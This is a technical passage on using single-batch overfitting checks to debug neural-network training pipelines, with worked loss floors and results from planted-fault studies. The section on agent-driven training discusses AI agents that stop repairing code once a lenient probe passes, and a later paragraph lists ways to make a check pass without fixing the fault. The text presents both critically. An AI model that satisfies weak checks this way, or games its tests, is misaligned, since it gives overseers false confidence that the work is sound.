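The notebook's single-batch run had the same stated settings, yet its loss ended at 2.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct token. The loss fell only 79% of the way from 10.82 to zero, and the floor for this batch should be close to zero unless two of the four sequences begin with the same token. The loss also jumped from 4.87 to 7.98 at step 13, then came back down at the next step. According to the notebook, a falling loss is enough evidence to move on to the full dataset, but that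 standard is too lenient. The loss was still falling at step 49, so the obvious next step was to continue for several hundred more updates. If it then approached zero, the run had merely been slow. The cause of the nearly thousandfold difference between the runs is unknown. The notebook sets no random seed for this run, but chance alone seems an unlikely explanation, and the model code may differ.

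For comparison, the last column shows the same model without repetition. GPT-2's vocabulary covers many languages and symbols that never appear in Shakespeare, so the model can lower its loss a lot just by learning which tokens are common in the plays. The loss can therefore fall from 11.05 to about 6.7 without the model memorising any passage.

The notebook's time stamps show that these two runs and a third of the same length took about 22 seconds in total on a Tesla T4, an older Nvidia GPU.

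### Weaker automatic gates

Systems in which AI agents write and launch training runs need automatic checks, some of which are much weaker than an overfit check. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that ran more than 500 experiment cycles on four research projects with little human supervision. Before each launch, the agent has to complete a dry run, typically two updates long. The dry run stopped 18% of planned experiments, mostly because of mismatched array shapes, missing imports or inconsistent settings. Fewer than 3% of the runs that passed it crashed later.

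Those figures justify a dry run, which takes only a few seconds, but they concern faults that produce error messages. Two updates are too few to show whether the loss will approach its lowest possible value. Lightning AI's course sensibly puts the fast trial run first and batch overfitting second.

LinkedIn uses a somewhat longer test. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write PyTorch models, many of which replace models in older frameworks. Each candidate goes through a trainability probe, which by default trains it for 30 updates with a batch size of 256 on one GPU. The probe checks for non-finite gradients, outputs that are saturated or almost constant, and an unusually low initial loss. The loss must also fall. A 5% drop earns full credit for that part, but a smaller drop can still pass.

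Requiring the loss to fall by 5% is a weak test. With ten classes, the loss only has to go from 2.30 to 2.19. The loss of a classifier with the double softmax can fall by 37% before it gets stuck at 1.46, so that classifier could earn full credit. The loss in the notebook's GPT-2 run on fresh batches also fell by 37% in the first 30 steps, although the model was far from fitting any of its text. The test for almost constant outputs should catch an important fault that the loss test alone would miss, a network that ignores its inputs and learns only how common each label is.

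People running an overfit check could also test for a low initial loss. Suppose half the positions in a batch of text are padding. If the code sets their losses to zero but still divides the sum by the total number of positions, GPT-2's loss will start at about 5.4 instead of 10.8. The loss can still go to zero, so an overfit check that uses only the final loss would pass.

Ray and colleagues say they haven't tested how well the scoring thresholds predict the results of full training. Of 115 attempts, 92 completed full training, and 77 of those 92 produced models that met the quality requirements. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 15 had faults that a stricter probe would have caught. Some may have been correct models that performed too poorly to meet the requirements.

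The passing threshold matters more when an agent makes the repairs. At LinkedIn, the agent receives the results of a failed check, edits the code and tries again, with a median of four rounds and a maximum of 17. An agent that stops once the probe passes has no reason to look for a fault that still allows a 5% drop. An overfit check in each round would be stricter, and since this stage takes a median of 6.3 hours, a few extra minutes per round would probably make little difference.

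### Framework options and regression tests

PyTorch Lightning's `overfit_batches` setting is for this check. A value of 10 means ten batches, and 0.01 means 1% of the training data. A fixed number is usually safer, since 1% of 50,000 images is 500, but 1% of ten million is 100,000, which is far too many for a quick check. The setting also turns off shuffling, so every pass uses the same batches.

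The setting's effect on validation depends on the version of PyTorch Lightning. One version of the documentation says that the setting disables validation, while an older version of the software ran validation and testing on the training batches. A script that uses validation accuracy to decide whether the check has passed could therefore work in one version but have no value to read in another. With validation disabled, the practitioner also has to run the evaluation code on the small set separately.

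An overfit check can run automatically whenever someone changes the code. Hugging Face's *Writing model tests* describes the tests for Transformers, its library of published model architectures. The standard tests for text-generating language models include overfitting a small batch. These tests use tiny versions of each model with random weights, small enough to finish in seconds without a GPU, and they run on every proposed code change unless marked as slow. The standard tests for models that combine text with images or audio don't include the overfitting test.

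Such a test needs maintenance, as its history shows. The log for *test ci training for text model only*, the code change that introduced it, includes entries about assertions on the gradient's size and on the text the model generates after training. The developers also loosened a threshold and skipped a model called BLT until someone could fix it. The same log includes a repair to how another model, RecurrentGemma, sets up its internal memory, so the new test may have exposed a real fault there. A later change, *Fix BLT training_ci overfit test*, got BLT's test working by turning off its cache, adjusting the thresholds and giving the model its own weight initialisation.

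Loosening a threshold also makes it easier for broken code to pass. False alarms create pressure to loosen thresholds, and they add up quickly. If each correct model fails by chance in 1% of runs, a library that tests 100 models will see at least one false alarm in 63% of its test rounds. Fixing the random seed prevents most of these false alarms, because a model that passed once will pass again unless the code changes. For full reproducibility, the developers of PyTorch Lightning advise setting the seeds and turning on an option that makes the calculations deterministic.

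A fixed seed tests only one random start, so a change could make one start in five fail while the chosen seed keeps passing. To allow for normal variation, the threshold can be set slightly above the worst final loss from perhaps 20 seeds, run when the test is written. The test can then use one seed for everyday changes and several seeds overnight.

Results also vary slightly between GPU generations, even with the same seed, so Hugging Face keeps separate expected outputs for different GPUs in its tests of full-size models. An overfit test can avoid most of that work by requiring the final loss to be below a limit instead of matching an exact value.

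## Reading a run that fails

When a run misses its pass mark, the shape of the loss curve narrows down the possible causes. In *Lecture 7* from the Full Stack Deep Learning course, Tobin sorts failures on a single batch into four patterns: the error goes up, explodes, oscillates or plateaus. Two other sets of notes, *DNN Troubleshooting* and *Overfitting*, use the same four. The table combines their lists of causes, with a few additions, and gives a first test for each pattern.

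| Loss curve | Common causes | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Flipped sign in the loss or gradient, learning rate too high | Take one update with a tiny learning rate |
| Blows up or becomes NaN | Exponentials, logarithms or divisions, learning rate too high, unscaled inputs | Find the first non-finite number |
| Jumps around | Learning rate too high, labels or inputs that change between updates | Compare the arrays from two consecutive updates |
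| Goes flat | Learning rate too low, regularisation, wrong input to the loss, blocked gradients | See whether the weights change |

A high learning rate appears in three of the four rows, so people often try lowering it first. This is a useful test, but it often doesn't fix the problem well.

### A loss that rises or blows up

If a programmer drops a minus sign from the update, every step moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss. To test their debugging tool, TheDeepChecker, Ben Braiek and Khomh planted faults in working programs. One predicted cars' fuel efficiency with an average error below 1.85 miles per gallon, but with the gradient's sign flipped, the average error was 17 million.

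When the loss rises, taking one very small step can show whether the cause is a flipped sign or a learning rate that is too high. With plain gradient descent, one update at a tiny learning rate η should lower the loss by about η times the sum of the squared gradient components. If that sum is 4 and η is 0.0001, the loss should fall by about 0.0004. With a flipped sign, it rises by about 0.0004 instead, and it still rises no matter how small η is. If the sign is right and the learning rate was too high, the loss falls once η is small enough.

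If the sign of the loss is flipped, so that the code minimises ln p instead of −ln p, the loss starts at −2.30 for ten classes and falls without limit while accuracy drops to zero. The falling curve can be mistaken for successful training by someone who overlooks the negative values.

If the loss is infinite or NaN ("not a number") before the first update, the learning rate can't be the cause, and the fault is in the data, the initial weights or the arithmetic. Arithmetic faults usually come from exponentials, logarithms or divisions. In 32-bit floating point, e raised to any score above about 88.7 overflows to infinity, and a hand-written softmax then divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN. A probability can also round to exactly zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

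A fault that produces NaN only occasionally is harder to catch. Ben Braiek and Khomh asked two professional engineers to repair each of ten faulty programs from Stack Overflow by following TheDeepChecker's messages. In two of the programs, the loss sometimes became NaN because a hand-written cross-entropy multiplied a target of 0 by the logarithm of a probability that had reached 0. The engineers missed this fault in both programs and changed other things. The tool had reported the NaN only as a diverging loss, and the fault appears only for rare values. The most reliable repair is to use the library's own loss function, which takes raw scores and avoids the multiplication.

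If the loss is finite at first and then grows by a similar factor at each update, the steps are probably too large for the curvature of the loss. TheDeepChecker treats a quantity as diverging if it at least doubles at every step for several steps in a row. A learning rate that is too high can cause this, and so can large inputs. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature grows with the square of the inputs, so using pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 lowers the highest stable learning rate by a factor of about 65,000.

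### A loss that jumps around

TheDeepChecker measures how jumpy a loss curve is with a smoothness ratio, which is the share of recorded losses at which the curve doesn't change direction. A steadily falling loss scores 1. Random noise around a fixed level scores about 0.33, because a random sequence reverses direction at about two points out of three. The tool warns when the ratio is below 0.5.

Dividing the learning rate by ten usually shows whether the steps are too large. If the loss still jumps, the cause may be something that changes between updates, such as dropout or augmentation left on, or a faulty shuffler that reorders the inputs without their labels on every pass. With ten photographs, one from each of ten classes, and a new random pairing on each pass, the best the network can do is give every class a probability of 0.1, so its loss can't stay below 2.30 for long. The loss also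 tends to spike at the start of each pass, when the pairing changes. This fault doesn't appear when the practitioner trains on one stored batch, because the pairing never changes.

The timing of jumps in the loss can also help diagnose the problem. If the small set has four batches and the loss peaks at every fourth update, one batch is harder than the others, perhaps because it contains conflicting labels. Occasional spikes as the loss falls are normal, as Cohen and colleagues found.

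### A loss that goes flat

A flat curve is the most ambiguous of the four. *Debugging deep learning models* (2020), a post by the computer security company Sophos, lists three early signs that a model isn't learning: the loss doesn't change, the model outputs little more than the class frequencies, or it outputs nearly the same thing every time.

If the loss is the same to the last digit at every update, the weights probably aren't changing. The recorded gradient size shows whether the gradients are blocked or the optimiser was given the wrong weights, such as those of an earlier copy of the model. If the loss falls a little and then levels off, the output biases may be learning while the inputs have no effect.

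These two faults look identical when every class is equally common, because guessing the class frequencies then gives ln K, which is also the starting loss. An uneven small set separates them. Suppose ten photographs come from four of the ten classes, with four, three, two and one photographs each. A network whose weights don't change stays near 2.30. A network that ignores its inputs but can learn its biases falls to

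−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28

and stops there.

A loss that looks flat can still be falling. In *Sanity check not working*, a user of a course notebook reports that the loss on a tiny subset stayed near 2.3 for 100 passes when it should have reached zero, and concludes that the network is guessing at random. Each pass was a single update. The last three losses were 2.2498, 2.2493 and 2.2488, with an accuracy of 20%, so the loss was still falling by 0.0005 per update. It had fallen by 0.054 over the 100 updates from a start of ln 10 = 2.3026, which is also about 0.0005 per update. If the run had reached a floor, this rate would have slowed.

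The steady fall means that at least some gradients were reaching some weights, so the most likely cause is a learning rate that was too low for 100 updates. At that pace, the loss would have needed about 4,500 more updates to reach zero. The report doesn't give the learning rate, and there could still be a second fault, such as one that stops the inputs from affecting the predictions. If the subset had 20 examples, for instance, always guessing the most common label would often get four of them right, or 20%, and learning only the label frequencies would typically bring the loss down to about 2.1. Raising the learning rate tenfold would test for both faults. With plain gradient descent, the loss should then fall by about 0.005 per update at first, and if it goes well below the level set by the label frequencies, the inputs are having an effect.

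In a contrasting case from the PyTorch forum thread *Cross Entropy loss is not decreasing*, the loss over six passes was 2.309, 2.297, 2.308, 2.303, 2.304 and 2.306, which is scatter around ln 10 with no trend. The person who posted it blamed a poor local minimum and suggested removing a softmax, lowering the learning rate or changing the optimiser. Making all three changes at once wouldn't show which one mattered. A loss this close to ln 10 shows only that the predictions are no better than giving every class equal probability.

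Having too many weights for the data is very unlikely to explain a loss that falls slowly, since extra weights make a small set easier to fit. The person asking in the earlier forum thread, *Loss of single batch optimization*, wonders about this explanation for a hypothetical loss that goes from 5.5 to 4.7 in 1,000 updates. Too few updates, a low learning rate or a bug are all more likely causes.

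### Loss values that identify a fault

Some faults stop the loss at a value that the practitioner can calculate in advance. The best known is the double softmax, which for ten classes can't go below 1.46. To see why no network can do better, let q_1 to q_K be the probabilities from the first softmax, and let c be the correct class. The loss function treats these probabilities as scores, so the loss is

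−q_c + ln(e^(q_1) + … + e^(q_K))

For any given q_c, the other probabilities add up to 1 − q_c, and the sum of their exponentials is smallest when they are all equal. The loss then depends only on q_c and falls as q_c rises, so the minimum is at q_c = 1, with all the others at 0:

−1 + ln(e + K − 1) = ln(1 + (K − 1)/e)

| Classes | Starting loss, ln K | Lowest loss with a double softmax |
|---|---|---|
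| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 50,257 | 10.82 | 9.82 |

With many classes, the whole run can lower the loss by only about 1.

The double softmax also slows training. When all ten probabilities are 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's raw score is −0.09 instead of −0.9, because the first softmax multiplies every slope by 0.1. With 1,000 classes, the slopes are 1,000 times smaller than with a single softmax. A run with plain gradient descent may therefore look stuck at ln K long before it gets near the value in the last column. Adam largely cancels this effect by rescaling each step.

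In the same *Cross Entropy loss is not decreasing* thread, someone pointed out that the user's code was computing log_softmax(softmax(z)), a mistake their own students often made. Removing the extra softmax brought the loss down, but accuracy still didn't improve, and the next reply asked to see the function that computes accuracy. No one in the thread reports a plateau at 1.46. Ben Braiek and Khomh's collection of real faults also includes a GitHub project that was fixed by removing redundant softmax layers.

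If the softmax is taken across the batch instead of across the classes, each class's probabilities add up to 1 over the examples. With 30 examples, three per class, the loss then starts at ln 30 = 3.40 instead of 2.30. It can't go below ln 3 = 1.10, because the three examples of a class share a total probability of 1. With exactly one example per class, the loss starts at 2.30 and can approach zero, so it doesn't show the fault. To test for the fault, Ben Braiek and Khomh compute the loss of one example and take its gradient with respect to every input in the batch. Only the gradient for that example's own input should be non-zero. Batch normalisation has to be off for this test because it legitimately mixes examples too.

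Regression has a similar fault. Suppose the predictions form a column of n numbers and the targets form a flat list of n numbers. Many libraries will silently expand both into an n-by-n table and subtract every target from every prediction. The average squared error over the table is

(average of (u_i − ȳ)²) + (variance of the targets)

where u_i is the prediction for example i and ȳ is the mean target. The loss is lowest when every prediction equals the mean, and it can't go below the variance. For the targets 46, 48, 52 and 54, it stops at 10. A network that ignores its inputs stops at the same value, so the practitioner has to print the shapes of both arrays to tell the two faults apart.

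An output layer with the wrong range also makes the loss level off at a recognisable value. A ReLU at the end of a regression network can't produce negative numbers, so with the targets −1 and 1 the best predictions are 0 and 1, and the average squared error can't fall below 0.5.

### Narrowing the search

When the curve and the final value aren't enough to identify the fault, it helps to run the quickest tests first. The quickest is to print the arrays that enter the model and the loss function: their shapes, number types, smallest and largest values, and a few labels. Tobin puts wrong shapes first in a list of the five most common bugs, because they can fail without raising an error. TheDeepChecker looks for input columns that never vary and for values that aren't finite. It also doubles a batch by duplicating its examples, which shouldn't change the loss. If the loss doubles, the code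 is adding up the losses instead of averaging them.

The next step is to shrink the small set to one example. If the network can't fit a single example, the fault is probably in the loss, the gradients, the optimiser or the learning rate. If it fits one example but not two with different labels, the inputs may not be affecting the output, or the two examples may be nearly identical. If it fits ten but not 1,000, the practitioner can halve the set repeatedly, each time keeping the half that fails. Nine halvings reduce 1,000 examples to about two. If both halves pass on their own, an example in one half may conflict with an example in the other, or the full set may need more updates.

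After that, the practitioner saves a copy of all the weights, runs a few updates and compares the new weights with the copy. The weights should have changed in every layer that is supposed to learn. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a common mistake in which a programmer copies the code for one layer several times and forgets to change one copy's input and output, which leaves that layer disconnected.

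If the weights in every layer are changing, the next step is to measure by how much. The usual measure is the average size of an update divided by the average size of the weights, calculated for each layer. In an example from IIT Kharagpur slides, updates of 0.0002 and weights of 0.02 give a ratio of 0.01, which the slides describe as about okay, though they suggest aiming for around 0.001. TheDeepChecker warns when the ratio is outside the range from 0.0001 to 0.1. The first few updates can exceed that range without harm. The ratio is meaningless for biases that start at zero, so it is best to measure only the weights.

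This measurement has to start at the first update. In one of Ben Braiek and Khomh's experiments, a high learning rate left most of a small image classifier's ReLU units outputting zero, and the classifier ended at 11.34% accuracy on ten digits. The damage probably happened in the first few updates. The tool gave no warnings about update speed, and someone who looked only at later updates might have concluded that the learning rate was too low.

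A numerical gradient check comes next, and mainly for code with hand-written operations or gradients, since the library computes the rest. The check nudges one weight by h in each direction and compares

(L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

with the slope from backpropagation. For L = w³ at w = 1, the true slope is 3. With h = 0.01, the two-sided formula gives 3.0001, while nudging in one direction only gives 3.0301. Ben Braiek and Khomh accept a relative difference below 0.01. They advise using only a few examples and a random selection of weights, switching off regularisation and dropout, and training briefly first, because the initial weights can hide a faulty gradient.

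64-bit numbers are much safer for a gradient check, because the rounding error with 32-bit numbers can be larger than a small slope. Near 2.3, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000002 apart, so with h = 0.00001, rounding alone can shift the estimated slope by about 0.01. A gradient check tests only whether the slopes match the loss that the code computes. A double softmax therefore passes, because its slopes are correct for the wrong loss.

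The last step is to swap in parts that are known to work, one at a time. If a linear classifier fits the batch with the same data, loss and optimiser, the fault is probably in the model. If the original model fits with Adam but not with the project's own optimiser, the fault may be in that optimiser or its settings. If nothing fits, it may be in the data or the loss function. For a model that copies a published design, Tobin recommends stepping through the official implementation line by line and checking that both versions give the same output. With the same weights loaded into both, the first layer whose outputs differ is the place to look for the fault. Tobin trusts unofficial versions less, because almost all of those on GitHub have bugs.

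### When the code is correct

A pipeline can fail the check even when every line does what the programmer intended. The simplest reason is a learning rate that is too low or a run that is too short, as in the course notebook. It is easy to misjudge whether a loss is falling too slowly. TheDeepChecker's rule requires the loss to fall by at least 5% at each update, but once a healthy cross-entropy run is falling like 1/t, its loss drops by only about 1% per update by update 100.

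Dead ReLU units are another cause. A unit whose input is negative for every example outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it can't recover on its own. Wide layers usually have enough live units to compensate, but narrow ones may not. Suppose a network has ten hidden layers of four units each, with random weights and zero biases. For any one example, each unit has an even chance of being off, so a layer has a 1/16 chance of being completely off. The chance that this happens in at least one layer is about 48%. When a layer is off for two examples with different labels, the network gives both the same scores, and neither example produces any gradient in the earlier layers. Leaky ReLU avoids this by letting a small part of a negative input through.

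High learning rates and large negative biases can kill units during training. TheDeepChecker reports a layer as dead when more than half of its units have output almost nothing over the last ten recorded updates.

The initial weights can cause a failure in two ways. If all the weights in a layer start at the same value, its units all compute the same output and receive the same gradient, so a layer of 50 units behaves like a layer of one. If every weight starts at zero, the hidden units output zero and only the output biases can learn, so the loss stops falling at the level set by the label frequencies. Starting only the last layer at zero is harmless, because that layer receives a gradient on the first step and the earlier layers receive one after the first update.

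The scale of the weights matters more in deeper networks. For ReLU layers, Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend a rule from He and colleagues that sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. This keeps the signal about the same size from layer to layer. If the weights are half as large as the rule gives, the signal halves at every layer and is about a million times smaller after 20 layers. If they are twice as large, the signal doubles at every layer and the loss may diverge. Normalisation layers hide much of this problem.

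Strong weight decay can also hold the loss well above zero. You can detect this by printing the gradients of the penalty and the loss separately. In Ben Braiek and Khomh's fuel-efficiency program, a heavy penalty kept the network from fitting its batch and raised its average error from less than 1.85 to 7.05 miles per gallon.

Batch normalisation can give misleading results on very small training sets. It subtracts each unit's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. With one example in a fully connected layer, each unit's average is its own value, so the normalised value is zero for any input. The network can still fit that example through its biases, but its output changes in evaluation mode, which uses running averages. The practitioner may then look for a bug in the evaluation code. PyTorch raises an error instead of training such a layer on one example.

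Batch normalisation also causes problems with a training set of two examples, because it turns a unit's two values into almost exactly 1 and −1, whatever they were. A small change to the earlier weights doesn't alter those numbers, so the earlier layers receive almost no gradient and look frozen even though the code is correct. Convolutional layers are less affected because their normalisation also averages over the positions in each image. For networks with batch normalisation, a full batch is a better small set than two examples.

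Finally, some architectures give the same output for certain different inputs, whatever their weights are. Networks for graphs, such as molecules, usually update each node by combining its own numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, repeat this for several rounds, and then add up all the nodes. Such a network gives the same output for a ring of six identical atoms and for a graph made of two separate rings of three of those atoms. Every atom in both graphs starts with the same numbers and has two neighbours, so all twelve atoms have the same numbers as each other after every round, and the two totals are equal. If the graphs have different labels, the loss on the pair can't go below ln 2 = 0.69. Giving each atom one extra input, the number of three-atom rings it belongs to, would separate them.

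Text models that average word vectors without recording position can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The practitioner can detect such cases by feeding both inputs to several freshly initialised copies of the network. If the scores agree to within rounding every time, either the architecture can't separate the two inputs or preprocessing has made them identical.

### Two repairs from Stack Overflow

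One of the ten programs that Ben Braiek and Khomh gave the engineers couldn't fit a single batch because it applied a ReLU to the output scores. The programmer had written one function to build every fully connected layer, and the function always added a ReLU. The ReLU on the output blocks the gradient, though it doesn't raise the lowest possible loss, since the correct class's score can still grow without limit while the others stay at zero.

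Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the raw scores are −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. After the ReLU they are 0, 0.4 and 0, and the loss is 1.25. The slope for the correct score is zero because the score is negative. Without the ReLU, the slope would be about −0.75, and training would raise the score. This example can change only the second score, which falls until it reaches zero. All three classes then have a probability of one third, the loss is ln 3 = 1.10, and every slope is zero.

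Updates from other examples may free some of the stuck scores. With ten classes, an example whose correct score stays at or below zero has a loss of at least 2.30, so if four out of ten examples are stuck, the average loss can't go below 0.92. TheDeepChecker reported that gradients were vanishing in the last layer from the first updates, which led both engineers to inspect that layer and remove the ReLU. The tool then warned that the loss was too close to zero and suggested a lack of regularisation, a warning that in an overfit check means the repair worked.

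In another program, the loss diverged at a learning rate of 0.5. Stack Overflow users recommended lowering the rate to 0.0005, and the program then trained. When the two engineers worked through the same program with TheDeepChecker, its first warning was about unscaled inputs. They normalised the inputs and added the missing biases, but kept the learning rate at 0.5.

For example, a linear model with two weights, trained with squared error on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 100), has a curvature of 1 for the first weight and 10,000 for the second, so the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, the model fits the second example in one update but needs about 46,000 updates to reduce the first example's error a hundredfold. If the programmer divides the second input by 100 instead, a learning rate of 0.5 halves both errors at every update, so seven updates reduce them more than a hundredfold.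 Lowering the learning rate stops the divergence, but the model still learns slowly from every small-valued input, and the loss may diverge again when the data or the model changes.

The same thing happened in other programs from the set. In one, Stack Overflow users had replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, and in another they had lowered the learning rate, but the engineers traced both failures to unscaled inputs. Once the second program's inputs were scaled, the tool warned that the weights were changing too slowly, and both engineers raised the learning rate, the opposite of the original advice. In a third program, the learning rate had seemed too high partly because the code summed the losses instead of averaging them, which multiplies the gradient by the batch size.

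Lowering the learning rate is sometimes the right fix. In one program, the engineers normalised the inputs and still had to reduce both the learning rate and the weight penalty. To find out whether a lower rate is needed, a practitioner can fix the suspected cause first and then rerun the check with the original settings. Other changes can make the check pass without fixing the fault, such as trying random seeds until one works, removing the examples that the network can't fit, or raising the pass mark. If nobody can explain why a change worked, undoing it and checking the input scale, the starting loss and the update size takes a few minutes and may reveal the fault it was hiding.

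## What a successful run does not show

A failed run prompts someone to look for the cause, but after a pass the practitioner normally starts full training, and any fault the check missed stays in the code. How often that happens depends on the share of faulty pipelines that pass, which two studies measured by deliberately adding faults to working code.

### Planted faults

Ben Braiek and Khomh started with three programs that trained well. One, a fuel-efficiency network, had two hidden layers of 64 units. A small convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 99.35% test accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, and a deeper one for CIFAR-10 reached 89.15% with Adam, batch normalisation and dropout. They planted one fault at a time in each program where that fault made sense, producing 26 versions with coding mistakes and 26 with bad settings.

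TheDeepChecker then ran its tests on every version, including an overfit check on a few examples per class. A classifier passes if it labels all of them correctly, and a regression network passes if its errors fall to about 0.001. The group of tests that includes this check took 7 to 21 seconds per network on a computer with a GeForce RTX 2080 graphics card. The paper lists every warning for every version.

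| Network | Coding mistakes that failed the check | Bad settings that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency | 4 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Digits | 3 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 11 |
| All three | 8 of 26 | 6 of 26 |

Only one of the 21 faulty CIFAR-10 versions failed the check. Part of the reason is probably that 100% accuracy is an easier target than an error of 0.001. The check is also less sensitive when a network has features that make it easy to train. Adam largely cancels a loss of the wrong scale, and batch normalisation compensates for badly scaled inputs. Unscaled inputs made the other two networks fail, but the CIFAR-10 network passed and ended four points below its normal accuracy.

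Some of the faults that passed did no real harm, while others ruined the final model:

| Fault that passed the check | Network | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images shuffled without their labels | CIFAR-10 | 89.15% | 10.09% |
| Sum and average swapped in the loss | Digits | 99.35% | 11.34% |
| Learning rate too low | CIFAR-10 | 89.15% | 53.73% |
| Double softmax | CIFAR-10 | 89.15% | 83.24% |
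| Batch normalisation averages never updated | CIFAR-10 | 89.15% | 84.35% |
| Double softmax | Digits | 99.35% | 99.29% |

Five faulty classifiers passed the check and then ended at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) planted 17 kinds of fault in a much wider range of models. The torchtest2 library runs 18 quick tests on a PyTorch model and a single batch. Gwardys developed it on 103 models, then froze the code and ran it on 191 models from families not used in development. For comparison, Gwardys also ran four simpler tests on each faulty model. The table gives the results for the 191 new models, counting a fault as caught only if the healthy version of the same model raised no alarm.

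| Test | Faults caught | Healthy models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One training step gives a finite loss | 0% | 0% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| An older library's checks that weights change and outputs are finite | 40% | 24% |
| Monitoring the loss, gradients and activations for 100 updates | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |

The overfit check also caught 24% of the faults in the first 103 models and 27% of those in 600 randomly generated networks. It almost never raised a false alarm, but the loss only had to fall by 10% within 100 updates to pass. torchtest2's version requires the loss to fall to a tenth of its starting value. With the same 100 updates, it gave warnings in 26 of 308 runs on healthy models, including some on large object detectors and models that label every pixel, which needed more time.

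A stricter pass mark wouldn't catch many of the faults that the test missed. Gwardys lists mixing between examples, ignored inputs, ignored attention masks, dropout left on after training, output-layer weights that start too large, and training a layer that should stay fixed. A network can memorise a batch despite any of these faults.

### How far a pass should raise confidence

Suppose a practitioner thinks there is a 50% chance that a new pipeline is sound. If every sound pipeline passes the check and 18 of 26 faulty ones do too, the chance after a pass is

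0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 18/26) = 0.59

In terms of odds, a pass multiplies the odds that the pipeline is sound by 26/18, or about 1.4. A practitioner who starts at 90% ends at 93%. The other measurements give similar answers:

| Faulty programs | Share that passed | Chance of a sound pipeline after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Braiek and Khomh, coding mistakes | 18 of 26 | 59% |
| Ben Braiek and Khomh, bad settings | 20 of 26 | 57% |
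| Ben Braiek and Khomh, real faulty programs | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Gwardys, 191 new models | 78% | 56% |

Passing torchtest2, a broader set of tests, is much stronger evidence that a model is healthy. The tests flagged 83% of the faulty versions and 6% of the healthy models, counting all alarms, including those the healthy model also raised. A clean report would therefore raise the same practitioner's confidence that the model is healthy from 50% to about 85%. Running the tests takes about a second for a typical model.

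None of these rates is a fair estimate for someone's own code, because the planted faults aren't representative of real ones. Ben Braiek and Khomh gave each kind of fault roughly equal weight, however common it is in practice. They also reworked any planted fault that produced no visible symptoms, which excludes the mildest ones. Each version had a single fault, but real programs often have several.

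The 20 real programs have the opposite bias, because someone had already noticed a problem with each one. Seven of the ten from Stack Overflow failed the overfit check, but only three of the ten from GitHub did. People tend to ask for help when a program won't learn at all, while a bug fix on GitHub often improves a project that already partly works. Neither group includes faults that nobody has noticed, which matter most when a program passes the check.

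Gwardys cites a 2024 study by Jahangirova and colleagues, which found that only a minority of the faults in five research collections met its conditions for realism. Gwardys also reviewed 18 real silent errors published by another research group, and judged that tests using just a model and one batch could detect only three of them. The rest included faults in distributed training, compilers and training frameworks.

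### Faults that only hurt on new data

A network can memorise a small set with wrong labels as easily as one with correct labels, as the random-label experiments showed. All three of Ben Braiek and Khomh's programs that shuffled the examples but not their labels passed the check.

The simplest test for this is a short run on more data, with some examples held out. Suppose there are 2,000 training images and 500 held-out ones in ten equally common classes. A network that learned from scrambled labels will get about 10% of the held-out images right, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Even an accuracy of 20% would be more than seven standard errors above that, so the test doesn't need a well-tuned model. TheDeepChecker instead records the training loss on the first batch of every pass and checks that it improves from pass to pass. It flagged all three programs.

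Both classifiers with the double softmax passed because the criterion was accuracy. They would have failed a test that required near-zero loss, since their loss can't go below 1.46 with ten classes.

A loss threshold can also miss the swapped sum and average. The correct cross-entropy sums over the K classes and averages over the m examples in the batch. If the code instead averages over the classes and sums over the examples, the loss is m/K times too large. With ten photographs in ten classes, m/K is 1, so the faulty loss equals the correct one and the check can't detect the fault. With a batch of 128 in the full run, the loss and its gradient are 12.8 times too large. The digit network, which used stochastic gradient descent, ended at 11.34% accuracy with this fault. The CIFAR-10 network, which used Adam, lost only about two percentage points.

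Computing the starting loss at the full run's batch size exposes this fault immediately, because the loss is 29.5 instead of 2.30. TheDeepChecker's test of the starting loss caught the fault in both networks.

A successful run does not show that batch normalisation will work after training. During training, each batch normalisation layer uses the average and variance of the current batch, and it keeps running averages of both for evaluation. If the code never updates the running averages, the network can memorise its batch perfectly and still give wrong answers in evaluation mode. Running the evaluation code on the memorised batch checks for this. TheDeepChecker does something similar, and warns if the loss changes by more than 50% between training and evaluation modes or if the hidden layers' outputs become too different.

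A successful run does not show that the code turns dropout off for evaluation. The practitioner disables dropout for the check, so a failure to turn it off has no effect until the full run. Gwardys tests for this bug by passing the same batch through the model twice in evaluation mode. If the two outputs differ, something random is still active.

Augmentation is also off during the check, so a successful run can't show whether augmentation distorts the images or leaves labels unchanged when they should change. Once the check passes, two short runs, one with augmentation and one without, can show whether it lowers accuracy on unaltered held-out images. The check also can't show problems caused by class imbalance if the small set has two examples of each class. If 95% of the real examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class will be right 95% of the time, so the practitioner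 should look at held-out accuracy for each class separately.

These tests take longer than the check. TheDeepChecker's tests for shuffled labels, bad augmentation and differences between modes took 12.5 minutes on the digit network and 27 minutes on the CIFAR-10 network, because they include ordinary training on the full data.

### Inputs that leak, vanish or mix

Some faults make the check easier to pass. If an off-by-one error gives a language model the next token as input, the model only has to learn to copy it. Its loss goes to zero on the repeated batch, as it would in a correct pipeline, and probably sooner. Held-out data doesn't expose the leak either, because the same code prepares those examples.

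A successful run does not rule out a leak of the answers into the model's input, but a test with random data does expose one. The model trains on sequences of random characters, with new sequences drawn for every update. If there are 27 equally likely characters, nothing in a correct input helps to predict the next character, so the average loss can't stay below ln 27 = 3.30. If it falls toward zero, the answers are reaching the model.

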